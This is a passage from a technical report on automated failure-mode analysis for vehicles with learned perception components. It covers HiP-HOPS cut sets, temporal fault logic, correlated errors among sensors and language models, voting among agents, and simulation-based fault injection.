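For the braking function, the substitutions give

$$\text{no braking} = \text{brakes fail} \;\text{OR}\; \text{planner crashes} \;\text{OR}\; \text{tracker crashes} \;\text{OR}\; (\text{detector misses AND radar fails})$$

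There are four minimal cut sets: three single failures and one pair. The pair is the missed pedestrian together with the dead radar, a combination the ordinary FMEA could not show.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the last step with four failures, A to D, and two system failures. System failure 1 happens if A occurs, or if B and C occur together. System failure 2 happens if A or B occurs, or if C and D occur together. The program turns these conditions into the following table.

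| Failure | Together with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | System failures 1 and 2 |
| B | Nothing | System failure 2 |
| B | C | System failure 1 |
| C | B | System failure 1 |
| C | D | System failure 2 |
| D | C | System failure 2 |

An ordinary FMEA would list C and D as having no effect on the system, and an engineer might reasonably take no action on them. The longer table shows that C can cause either system failure when combined with one other failure. It also shows that B, which directly causes system failure 2, can contribute to the other system failure.

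### Why working backwards saves work

A program that works forwards has to try a combination to determine whether it matters, as AutoSteve did with the car's lights. HiP-HOPS does not try most combinations. The five failures in the braking rules form ten pairs, and nine of these contain a failure that is enough on its own. The substitutions produce the tenth pair directly from the only AND in the rules.

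The saving is larger in a large system. Suppose a system has 1,000 failure modes and one function with two redundant channels, and a different set of 20 failure modes can disable each channel. Pairing each failure mode in one set with each in the other gives 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, compared with 499,500 in the full matrix. The count still grows with redundancy, since a third channel of the same kind would give 8,000 triples.

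Walker and colleagues report that the analysis typically takes seconds for systems with hundreds of components. Papadopoulos and colleagues report a few seconds for complex models with thousands of failure modes. Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues report the same in *A Synthesis of Logic and Bio-inspired techniques* for systems with many thousands of cut sets. These times do not include the time engineers spend writing the rules.

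At this speed, engineers can use the program to compare designs. For a ship's fuel system with nine parts, each with up to two spares, a designer compared 12 of the 19,683 possible designs by hand. An automatic search with HiP-HOPS found a better-value design, counting the price of the parts and the expected cost of running aground. In another study, the program searched about 36 million versions of a car's pre-collision braking system that differed in where and how they detected errors. In five minutes, it found eight good compromises between risk and cost, using assumed failure rates.

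The program also makes it easy to repeat the analysis after a design change. The satellite team in Duphily's guide failed to do this when it replaced its solar cells. But rerunning the program might not have helped, because a stored rule for a shorted diode could still have contained the old design's assumption about the current.

### Failures in sequence

The cut sets above do not record the order of failures. Walker and colleagues add it with Pandora, an extension of the logic of AND and OR with three operators for sequence:

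- **Before** (written X < Y): X and Y both occur, X earlier.
- **At the same time** (X & Y): both occur simultaneously.
- **First** (X | Y): X occurs, and Y either occurs later or never occurs.

The following table gives the value of each operator for every possible order of two failures.

| What happens | X before Y | X at the same time as Y | X first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X | False | False | True |
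| X, then Y | True | False | True |
| Both at once | False | True | False |
| Y, then X | False | False | False |
| Only Y | False | False | False |

If both failures occur, exactly one of three things must be true, so an ordinary AND splits into three parts:

$$X \cdot Y = (X < Y) + (X \,\&\, Y) + (Y < X)$$

Here the dot means AND and the plus sign means OR. Further laws let the program simplify long expressions and remove impossible ones, such as X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X.

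Their example is a system with a primary component, a standby and a switch that activates the standby when the primary fails. A broken switch matters only if it breaks before the primary fails or at the same moment. If it breaks afterwards, the standby is already running. Writing P, W and S for faults in the primary, switch and standby, the system fails when

$$P \cdot \big(S + (W < P) + (W \,\&\, P)\big) = P \cdot S + (W < P) + (W \,\&\, P)$$

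The P outside the brackets disappears from the last two terms because each already requires P to occur. An ordinary fault tree would give the cut set "primary and switch" without the order of the two failures. If the two orders are equally likely, leaving out the order roughly doubles the apparent contribution of the switch.

Ignoring the order of failures can also make a system look safer than it is. In *A Synthesis of Logic and Bio-inspired techniques*, Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a primary component with two back-ups. One monitor starts the first back-up when the primary fails, and another starts the second back-up when the first back-up fails. An ordinary fault tree includes the case in which all three components fail. But if the first back-up fails while idle, it never starts, so its monitor never detects it stopping and the second back-up stays off even though it works.

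The program turns the smallest dangerous sequences into a table with an extra column for the order. The table for the standby system leaves out the sequence in which the switch breaks after the primary, because it has no effect.

### Wheels that lock in a different order

Walker and colleagues also applied the method to a simplified brake-by-wire system, in which electronic signals replace the hydraulic link between pedal and wheels. Each wheel has a brake actuator and a rotation sensor. A shared data bus connects the actuators and sensors to two control units, and a comparator passes on a brake command only if both units agree. The researchers considered only failures that apply a brake permanently and lock the wheel.

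For any one wheel, the program found three minimal cut sets, each a single failure: a faulty actuator, a faulty bus, or a sensor that reads too high. The two control units don't protect against the sensor fault because both rely on the same sensor, so they make the same mistake and the comparator detects no disagreement. This assumes that no plausibility check would catch the bad reading.

They then rated the consequences of the car's two left wheels locking in each order.

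| What locks | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Front left only | Not critical; the other three wheels are unaffected |
| Front left, then rear left | Relatively critical; the car may veer into oncoming traffic |
| Both at the same time | Very critical; sudden braking and a strong turning force surprise the driver |
| Rear left, then front left | Limited; one rear wheel still grips |

If the front wheel locks first, the cause must be its actuator or its sensor, because a bus fault would lock both wheels at once. The rear wheel can then lock because of its actuator, its sensor or the bus, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 sequences for the second row. The program gets the same result algebraically by eliminating "bus before bus" as a contradiction. It also finds five ways for both wheels to lock at once. One is a bus fault alone, and the other four require two separate faults at the same instant, which would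 be a rare coincidence.

This is a good demonstration that one pair of failures can need several severity ratings. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the operators record only the order of the failures, so "before" could mean a tenth of a second or an hour. Locking a tenth of a second apart might surprise the driver as much as simultaneous locking.

The table also gives the wrong effect for a bus failure, which locks all four wheels. It lists "both left wheels lock at the same time", which produces a strong turning force. Four locked wheels would not pull the car to either side, although the driver could no longer steer. The researchers defined effects only for the left pair, but note that the analysis could cover three or four wheels.

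### Generating tables from design models

Papadopoulos and colleagues list Volvo, Honda, Toyota, Embraer and Honeywell among the companies that use versions of HiP-HOPS. Translation tools also let it read models in EAST-ADL, a language for describing car electronics.

Many companies now practise model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep one shared model of the system in place of separate documents. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, found four ways of connecting FMEA to such a model. Engineers can translate the model into one that a safety tool can read, run their own algorithm on it, use a package built into the modelling tool, or fill in standard diagrams by hand. They found no established standard. Commercial tools also connect fault trees to the design. Ansys' software manual *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* describes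 component fault trees, which store a small fault tree with each part of a model in SysML, a common language for system diagrams.

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reports that most FMEAs are still documents written in ordinary language with inconsistent terms, which makes them hard to reuse or connect to a model. It also notes that FMEA tends to overlook risks at interfaces between engineering disciplines. Generating the table from a model removes the first problem, but helps with the second only if the component rules describe what can go wrong at the interface.

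### Tables written by language models

Large language models can read the documents and diagrams that engineers already have. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (SAE, 2026), Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy gave general-purpose models architecture diagrams of several car systems. The models identified the components and signals, categorized the components and filled in an FMEA sheet with failure modes, causes and scores. The researchers then compared the output with answers that experienced safety engineers had approved.

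Accuracy was 92 per cent for extracting signals and categorising components, and between 70 and 90 per cent for severity, occurrence and detection scores. Complicated or badly drawn diagrams reduced accuracy, and the models could not reliably suggest new ways to detect failures. The researchers therefore had a person check the results.

An accuracy of 92 per cent is useful for a first draft, but a failure has to pass through several connections before it affects the vehicle. The braking function has four information connections: detector to tracker, radar to tracker, tracker to planner, and planner to brakes. If the model has an independent 92 per cent chance of getting each one right, it gets all four right only 72 per cent of the time. Similarly, if each of the three scores is right 80 per cent of the time, all three are right in about half of the rows. Newer models will probably do better,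 but none of these figures measures how many failure modes the draft leaves out.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) measured omissions in a language model's fault reports on aircraft engines. The reports covered 34 per cent of the relevant chains of cause and effect when the model relied on its own knowledge, and 71 per cent when the researchers gave it the FMEA. A general model therefore cannot replace the engineers' record of how a specialised machine fails.

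Language models also have difficulty following long chains of failures. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests how well they trace malfunctions through 126 fault trees averaging 140 nodes each, and attributes most of their errors to poor planning. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) warns that language models may invent signals, break the architecture's interfaces or ignore the causal constraints needed to analyse how failures spread.

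These results favour using a language model to read the documents and an exact program to do the reasoning. In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026), a language model extracts the system's behaviour from text, code and diagrams, and a conventional program checks that behaviour against safety rules. The researchers tested the method on three faulty designs. In one, the car accelerated despite detecting a pedestrian; in another, it braked without a sensor input it needed; and in the third, it braked before detecting anyone. The method detected and corrected such inconsistencies. But a language model also translated the safety guidelines into the formal rules, so if it mistranslated a guideline, the program would check designs against the wrong rule.

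The same division of work would suit HiP-HOPS. A language model could draft the rules for each component from its documentation, and HiP-HOPS could trace the combinations of failures. An engineer can check five rules for the braking function much more easily than a long table of pairs, because each rule concerns only one component.

### Failures that nobody named

HiP-HOPS finds causes only for the system failures that engineers name. If they name only "no braking" for the braking function, the program does not look for the causes of braking too late or braking for a shadow.

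Generating the table from a model of the architecture also cannot find the mismatch between the detector's confidence threshold of 0.5 and the planner's of 0.8. The detector's output meets its specification and the planner has no internal fault, so no rule connects the two. An engineer could add "planner ignores a pedestrian reported at 0.6" to the planner's rules, but would have to know about the mismatch first.

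The program also follows only the connections in the model. Hard braking tilts the camera, and adding that connection creates a loop because the camera also controls the brakes. HiP-HOPS includes the logic of a loop only once and gives a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that engineers can normally work out the final effect once the system settles into a steady state, but a car in an emergency stop never reaches a steady state.

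Shefa and Topcu favour a different method for such effects, functional failure identification and propagation. It simulates how a fault spreads from one function to others, and researchers have extended it to paths that the designers did not intend. For example, when one power substation shuts down, its load can shift to others not directly connected to it and overload them. Unlike FMEA, the method does not rank the failures it finds by risk.

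### A crude rule for the learned detector

Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is only as good as the failure data that designers provide. For some software, a program can derive that data. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) derives the failure logic for the inputs of an industrial safety system from its control program and passes it to HiP-HOPS. Engineers wrote the rules for the remaining parts by hand, and the result matched a separate reference model. This works because one can read in the control program's logic which wrong input leads to which wrong output, whereas a neural network contains no such readable logic.

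The braking rules therefore have one event, "detector misses the pedestrian", for everything that might go wrong inside the network. Even this crude rule is useful, because it shows that the radar is the only protection against a miss, whatever its cause.

The rules become more useful with two more deviations, a late brake command and weak brakes. Suppose that a missed pedestrian, a late detector, a slow tracker and a dead radar each make the brake command late, and that the car hits the pedestrian if the command is late and the brakes are weak. Together with the pair already found, this gives five dangerous pairs. Four of them are collisions in the double-failure matrix. In the fifth, a dead radar with weak brakes, the car stops 0.3 metres short of the pedestrian, so the rules are slightly too cautious there. They reproduce all four collisions without calculating stopping distances, but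 only because someone knew to combine lateness with weak brakes.

The rules fail when several delays add up. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the tracker is 0.4 seconds slow and the planner is 0.25 seconds late, the total delay is 1.15 seconds. The car travels 16 metres in that time, more than its 15.2-metre margin, and hits the pedestrian even though its brakes work perfectly. Under the rules, the three delays still produce only a single late command, which is harmless on its own.

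The rule also leaves out how long a miss lasts, because it has only "misses" and "does not miss". HiP-HOPS lets engineers define their own deviations, so they could split the event into a short gap, which the tracker or the car's stopping margin can absorb, and a long gap, which counts as an omission. The boundary would come from the stopping-distance calculation, but it changes with speed and road grip, so the engineers would need different rules for different situations.

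A third problem is that the rule for a detector is hard to reuse. Walker and colleagues recommend storing rules in a library because a pump's failures mostly do not depend on where the pump is. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) points out that perception faults often depend on the scene. Retraining the detector can also change which pedestrians it misses while its connections and rule stay the same.

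This distorts the probabilities most. HiP-HOPS can calculate the probability of a system failure from the failure rates of the parts, though Walker and colleagues consider this calculation suitable only for hardware. If engineers enter the detector's average miss rate, the calculated chance of losing both the detector and the radar is about a seventh of the chance at night. The crude rule gives the same pair of failures by day and at night, and the generated table would not show that the risk is higher at night than the average suggests.

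## Do learned components fail independently enough to ignore unlikely pairs?

Analysts who drop improbable pairs, as Price and Taylor did with their limit of one in a billion, get the probability of a pair by multiplying two failure rates. The general formula is

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(B \mid A)$$

where the last term is the probability of B in cases where A has happened. An analyst can replace it with the plain failure rate of B only if A makes B no more likely, which is what independence means. A broken radar cable and a worn brake pad probably come close to this. Two detectors looking at the same pedestrian may not.

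### The beta factor

A common-cause failure is a failure of several components produced by one shared cause, such as a power cut that stops two pumps. Reliability engineers often allow for it with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other component. (This β is unrelated to the one in the military criticality number.) If each component fails with probability $p$, both fail with probability

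$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

Two detectors that each miss one encounter in 1,000 would miss together once in a million encounters if their misses were independent. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that makes both miss, they miss together about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. Independent misses coincide less than once in a million encounters, so they add almost nothing to this rate.

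The first term also limits what better components can achieve. If engineers make both detectors ten times more reliable, the second term falls by a factor of 100, but the first falls only by a factor of ten. Adding a third detector that is vulnerable to the same cause does not change the first term.

The likelihood rule already keeps most pairs that involve single missed images, but it can wrongly discard pairs that involve long runs of misses, which are rarer. Suppose each of two detectors loses a pedestrian for more than a second in one encounter in 100,000. If the failures were independent, both would occur in one encounter in ten billion, so the rule discards the pair. With a beta factor of 0.1, the pair occurs in one encounter in a million, a thousand times the limit.

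Researchers usually measure the correlation ρ between errors, which is 0 if the components err independently and 1 if they always err together. For two components with the same small failure rate, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive

$$P \approx \rho p + p^2$$

For rare errors, the correlation therefore does almost the same job as the beta factor.

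### Joint misses in driving data

The most direct measurement for cars comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and noted which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. In the table below, the fourth column is the product of the second and third.

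| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The miss rates are high because the researchers scored single images, included distant and partly hidden objects, and counted a badly placed detection as a miss. A tracker would make up for many of these misses. But in every distance band, the two detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent. The implied correlation is about 0.16 within 10 metres and 0.5 beyond 50 metres.

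When a pedestrian was far away and returned few laser points, both detectors missed them in 82 per cent of cases. The data have no labels for light or weather, so the researchers could not measure how darkness or rain affects the pair. They left radar for future work.

Radar shares some weaknesses with lidar. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It notes that radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds calibration faults, which shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally. Redundancy works much better against a cause that affects only one sensor, such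 as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar still measures distance.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Researchers have far more data on language models, because hundreds of models have answered the same test questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on Helm and 42 per cent on HuggingFace. If models picked wrong answers at random, the rates would be 33 and 13 per cent.

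Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which an analyst needs to know to assess a pair of failures. Shared errors matter most where one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

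Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often language models fail together. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent.

Chen also shows that whether all models fail together depends on the question format. On a set of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right, probably because some model among dozens will guess correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same 10 of 79 questions. Most work given to language models is closer to writing an answer than to choosing one from a list.

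Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often three or more components fail together. Suppose each of three detectors misses 2 encounters in 1,000, and each pair misses 1 in 1,000 together. If a single condition defeats all three, they all miss together once in 1,000 encounters. If three conditions each defeat a different pair, they never all miss together. A double-failure matrix with the correct probability in every cell would be the same in both cases.

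### Why components fail together

Two components can be correlated without affecting each other at all, if both find the same inputs hard. Take two camera detectors with the miss rates used earlier (1 per cent by day and 20 at night, with a tenth of encounters at night), and suppose their errors are independent once the light is fixed. Together they miss

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.0041$$

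or about 0.4 per cent of pedestrians. Squaring the average miss rate of 2.9 per cent gives 0.08 per cent, which is about five times too low.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) describes shared physical causes of sensor errors, including a low sun that blinds optical sensors, gusts of rain, and objects that reflect little. These conditions last a few seconds, long enough to produce a run of misses.

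Shared training data is another cause of correlated errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers, varying one factor at a time. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 on handwritten letters and about 0.74 on small photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference.

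Kim and colleagues, however, found that language models with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often on HuggingFace, and models from the same company 6.6 points more often. The two results may be compatible, since language models that share an architecture often come from the same base model and so share training data. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. This is plausibly because good models mostly get only hard questions wrong, and these are hard for all of them.

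### What diversity gains

A second sensor is still useful. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector in Cao and colleagues' data found 72 per cent of the objects that the camera detector missed, compared with the 84 per cent expected if the two detectors had failed independently.

For language models, Chen compared nine answers from one strong model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 in the first group and 0.42 in the second. With three answers from each group, the mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more alike (a correlation of 0.59), the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance. When Chen combined models of unequal quality by simple majority vote, the weaker ones tended to outvote the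 best one, and accuracy on the harder questions fell by ten points on average.

Engineers can also try to train components to fail differently. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty for shared errors during training, which could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the networks were still far from independent. BMW's engineers trained the radar, lidar and camera channels on separately collected data, also to make them fail differently.

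Engineers are tempted to assume that sensors fail independently because this would greatly reduce the reliability each sensor needs. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, consider three sensors of which two must confirm an object, with a target of one dangerous error in a billion hours. If the sensors are independent, each may err about once in 670 hours, which a manufacturer can test on the road. If they are completely dependent, each must meet the whole target alone. In the same model, a correlation of 0.01 requires each sensor to err no more than once in about 30 million hours, which is less strict than the full target but still far more hours than a manufacturer could test on the road.

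Testing each sensor separately would not reveal whether sensors fail together. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and a two-out-of-three vote fails about once in 90,000 encounters if the sensors are independent. If some shared condition also defeated two of them once in 10,000 encounters, the vote would fail ten times as often, but 1,000 recorded encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues therefore treat independence as a first approximation and then model the shared causes for each scenario.

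### Voting among agents

Some developers claim that voting makes language-model agents very reliable. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, split a job into small steps, give each step to five agents and take the majority answer, expanding to as many as 13 agents if the vote is close. If each agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time and all err independently, a majority of five is wrong 0.12 per cent of the time, and a majority of 13 about once in a million. They report 3.4 errors per million steps on three kinds of office work.

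Their own measurements make this hard to believe. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between agents running the same model, 0.18 when the agents' answers were made more random, and 0.08 between models from different families. They also derive an upper limit for the error of a vote with correlated agents:

$$P \le (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{independent}} + \rho p$$

With ρ = 0.08 and $p$ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. The full expression is an upper limit, so the true rate could be lower, but guaranteeing 3.4 errors per million with 13 agents would require a correlation below about 0.00005. The paper gives 0.99 as the highest tolerable correlation because its formula calculates one minus the correct value.

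Calling in more agents after a close vote does not catch shared errors either. If five agents make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous and the system accepts the answer without calling in more. Patel and colleagues concede that voting cannot correct a bias that all agents share.

Other tests of voting found small gains or losses:

- **Colombian law:** 15 models voting together scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).
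- **Questions about images:** in *Hidden Clones* (2026), voting among 17 models beat the best one by 0.41 points. On some questions, several models from one family outvoted a correct answer.
- **Rough numerical estimates:** in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Averaging $n$ such answers is worth only $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so 30 answers are worth 1.65.

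Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models. In their model, shared errors stop the error rate of a majority vote from falling below a certain level, however many members vote. Setting the number of votes required according to how serious each kind of mistake is reduced the loss by 13 per cent compared with a simple majority, so the voting rule may deserve more attention than the number of voters.

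### Which rows to merge

If one external condition can cause several failures, the analyst should give that condition its own row and record all its effects there. For a braking function with a camera, radar and lidar, the list might begin like this.

| Shared condition | Failures to merge |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian far away or partly behind a van | Camera and lidar detectors both miss or report late |
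| Stationary obstacle | Radar and lidar both miss it |
| Low sun | Camera and lidar both lose the obstacle |
| Sensors out of alignment | Camera and lidar both give wrong positions |
| Kind of road user missing from shared training data | Camera and lidar detectors both give the wrong class |
| Heavy rain | Detectors report late; car brakes more weakly |

The last row pairs a learned component with an ordinary one. In the double-failure matrix, a missed pedestrian and brakes at half force led to a collision. Rain can produce both effects, since it can hide the pedestrian and a wet road also halves the braking, so an analyst might have been wrong to consider the combination unlikely. Werling and colleagues give a similar example, in which a slippery road causes the steering to fail and also weakens the braking meant to bring the car to a safe stop.

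Merging raises the number of cases slightly, from 378 to 392. Adding a lidar detector with eight failure modes to the 20 modes of the braking function gives 28 modes and 378 pairs, of which 64 combine a camera detector error with a lidar detector error. The six conditions replace these 64 pairs. Each condition needs one case of its own and one with each of the 12 failures outside the two detectors, which adds 78 cases.

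However, the new cases also cover combinations that would be triple failures in the ordinary count, such as a condition that defeats both detectors while the brakes are weak. Listing all such triples separately would take 64 × 12 = 768 cases. Dropping the 64 pairs loses little if the list of conditions is good. With a miss rate of one in 1,000 and a beta factor of 0.1, coincidental misses with no shared cause make up less than 1 per cent of the joint misses. An analyst who doubts the list can keep the pairs, for a total of 456 cases.

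The occurrence score of a merged row should come from counting joint failures in recorded encounters. If both detectors miss the same pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters, engineers need about 30,000 encounters to expect three joint failures. Proving that two detectors are independent enough to multiply their failure rates is much harder. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

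Even under a fixed condition, the analyst cannot safely multiply the components' failure probabilities. Cao and colleagues' detectors still missed objects together more often than independence would predict within each distance band. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were, and even in the most uncertain group the correlation between the networks' errors was between 0.23 and 0.45. A row for "pedestrian at night" therefore still needs its own beta factor, and 0.1 would be optimistic for two networks that use the same camera.

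## What does injecting faults into a simulation add to a written table?

Counting joint failures in recorded driving shows how often each row's failures occur together, but not what the car does next. For the braking function, the effects came from a stopping-distance formula, which works because the example is simple. A real car is harder to reduce to a formula because its controllers react to their own errors and its filters reject only some bad data. Simulation-driven FMEA fills the effects column by running a model of the system with the failure injected. AutoSteve did this for a car's lights, where each component was either active or inactive. Newer tools also simulate motion, timing and feedback.

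### The loop

One such tool, Simulink Fault Analyzer, works on models built in the engineering program Simulink. The analysis repeats the same steps for each fault.

1. **Signal:** The engineer picks a connection in the model, such as the measured speed.
2. **Fault behaviour:** The tool offers eight: add noise, stick at zero, stick at another constant, multiply the value, add an offset, delay it by one step, reverse its sign, or drop its sign.
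3. **Trigger:** The fault starts at a set time, when a condition becomes true (such as a speed above 50 rpm), or when someone clicks a button.
4. **Runs:** The engineer runs the model without the fault, which engineers call the golden run, and then with it.
5. **Comparison:** The difference between the two runs goes into the effects column.

The fault sits in a separate block on the connection, so it cannot become part of the design by accident. Lee, Lee and Na, in *Automatic Failure Mode and Effect Analysis of Electronic Fuel Injection Model*, call this block a saboteur. They compare the model with and without it, because the block itself might change the model's behavior.

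Suppose the planner's brake command sticks at zero for half a second while the car is braking from 50 km/h for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The car would stop with 15.2 metres to spare without the fault, 8.2 metres if the fault starts just as braking begins, and 11.7 metres if it starts once the car has slowed to 25 km/h. A written table would probably have one row for both fault cases, "brake command interrupted".

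### An electric bicycle

Engineers first demonstrated simulation-driven FMEA on the flight controls of an unmanned ultralight helicopter. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, then tried it on the motor controller of an electric bicycle. The controller compares the speed the rider has selected with the measured speed and adjusts the power. A second sensor detects which of six sectors the rotor is in, and the electronics use this to select which windings to switch on. The designers had spent about 100 hours building the Simulink model and had not analysed its safety.

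Two of the researchers proposed 15 faults, and the controller's designer scored each out of 5 for plausibility, frequency and criticality. The researchers kept every fault that scored 3 or more on at least one of these. This removed two faults, amplification errors in the speed sensor and in the sector sensor, which had scored 1 on all three. The researchers modelled the other 13 in the tool. The designer judged seven of the models correct, and the other six needed minor corrections.

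The designer then predicted the effect of each fault, and the researchers compared the predictions with the simulations. Eight predictions matched, and the five that did not are below.

| Fault | Designer's prediction | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sector sensor | Very high currents; motor stops | Simulation halts with an error, because the sensor reports a sector 0 that does not exist |
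| Sector sensor stuck at one value | High currents; motor slows, stops and stays still | High currents; speed oscillates, and the controller overreacts when the fault ends |
| Noise on the controller's output | Large oscillations in the motor currents | Slight, constant oscillations |
| Controller's output amplified | Bicycle tries to accelerate unnecessarily | Output oscillates, then returns to normal |
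| Controller's output stuck | Motor accelerates until it reaches a balance or the fault ends | Speed and currents swing between very high and very low |

The stuck output was the most worrying. The bicycle reached about 40 km/h, above the legal limit of 25 km/h, and then slowed at about 2 m/s² without the rider braking. An engineer working from the prediction might have added a speed limiter without considering the sudden slowing, which could unbalance the rider.

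However, a surprise does not prove that the simulation was right, and nobody compared these results with a real bicycle. The noisy sector sensor exposed a bug in the model, where the inverter (the part that feeds current to the windings) could not handle an invalid sector, so the table still lists no effect for that fault. The speed swings occurred because the stuck-output fault kept switching on and off. By default, the tool removes a fault as soon as its trigger condition stops being true, so a permanently stuck output might have behaved much as the designer predicted. The predictions also came from only one person, a co-author of the study.

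The exercise had benefits besides revealing the five mismatches. Defining faults precisely led the designer to think of others, in the battery and the inverter, that had never come up during the design. The team also tested a back-up speed sensor that takes over when noise in the main sensor passes a threshold. In the simulation, it kept the bicycle at the selected speed.

The researchers estimated that designing the faults took six months, or about two weeks for each fault they kept. They spent most of that time learning enough about the motor, the battery and the rest of the system to identify realistic faults. Simulation therefore automated filling in the effects column, but filling in the failure modes column took as much work as before. A second analysis of the same bicycle should be much quicker.

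Faults with a shared cause also needed extra work, because the tool can activate faults on several signals in one run but cannot apply one fault to several signals. Electromagnetic interference would put the same noise on every nearby cable, so Bombarda and colleagues created a dummy signal with the value zero, injected noise into it, and added the result to each affected signal. The same method could simulate a merged row such as "heavy rain", with one trigger that delays the detector and weakens the brakes.

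### What engineers inject into driving systems

In a driving system with learned components, engineers can inject faults at three points.

| Point of injection | Examples | What the fault represents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | No data, noise, delay, wrong alignment, partly blocked image | Broken cable, interference, a knocked mounting, dirt on the lens |
| Output of a learned component | Missed pedestrian, ghost object, wrong position | A perception error, whatever caused it |
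| Computing hardware | Flipped bit in a memory or register | Radiation, ageing or a defect in the chip |

A simulation shows how the network reacts when a fault in the sensor data passes through it. Su, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems*, found that a learned object detector coped with daylight and dawn but not with having part of the camera's view covered. They gave no figures.

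Injecting errors into the network's output lets the simulation run without the network, which reduces computation. MoSAFE's developers injected consecutive missed detections to confirm their error pattern. But the engineer has to decide which errors to inject and find out separately how often the network makes them. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a framework for injecting such errors that does not depend on which component produced them.

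Flipped bits are traditional hardware failures, and ISO 26262 covers them. But their effects depend on the network, because a changed weight may alter its output for every image or for none.

### Autoware with failed sensors

*Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) connected the Autoware driving software to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and altered the sensor data passing between them. A simulated van drove a town route with a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and a junction without signals. The van first made 25 runs with ordinary sensor noise and finished all of them without incident.

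A single permanent fault was then injected in each of 50 runs, one run for each combination of five measurements, two types of fault (no data and severe noise) and five places along the route where the fault could start.

| Measurement | No data | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 stops without reaching the destination |
| Gyroscope (rate of turning) | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 stop, 1 departure from the lane |
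| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
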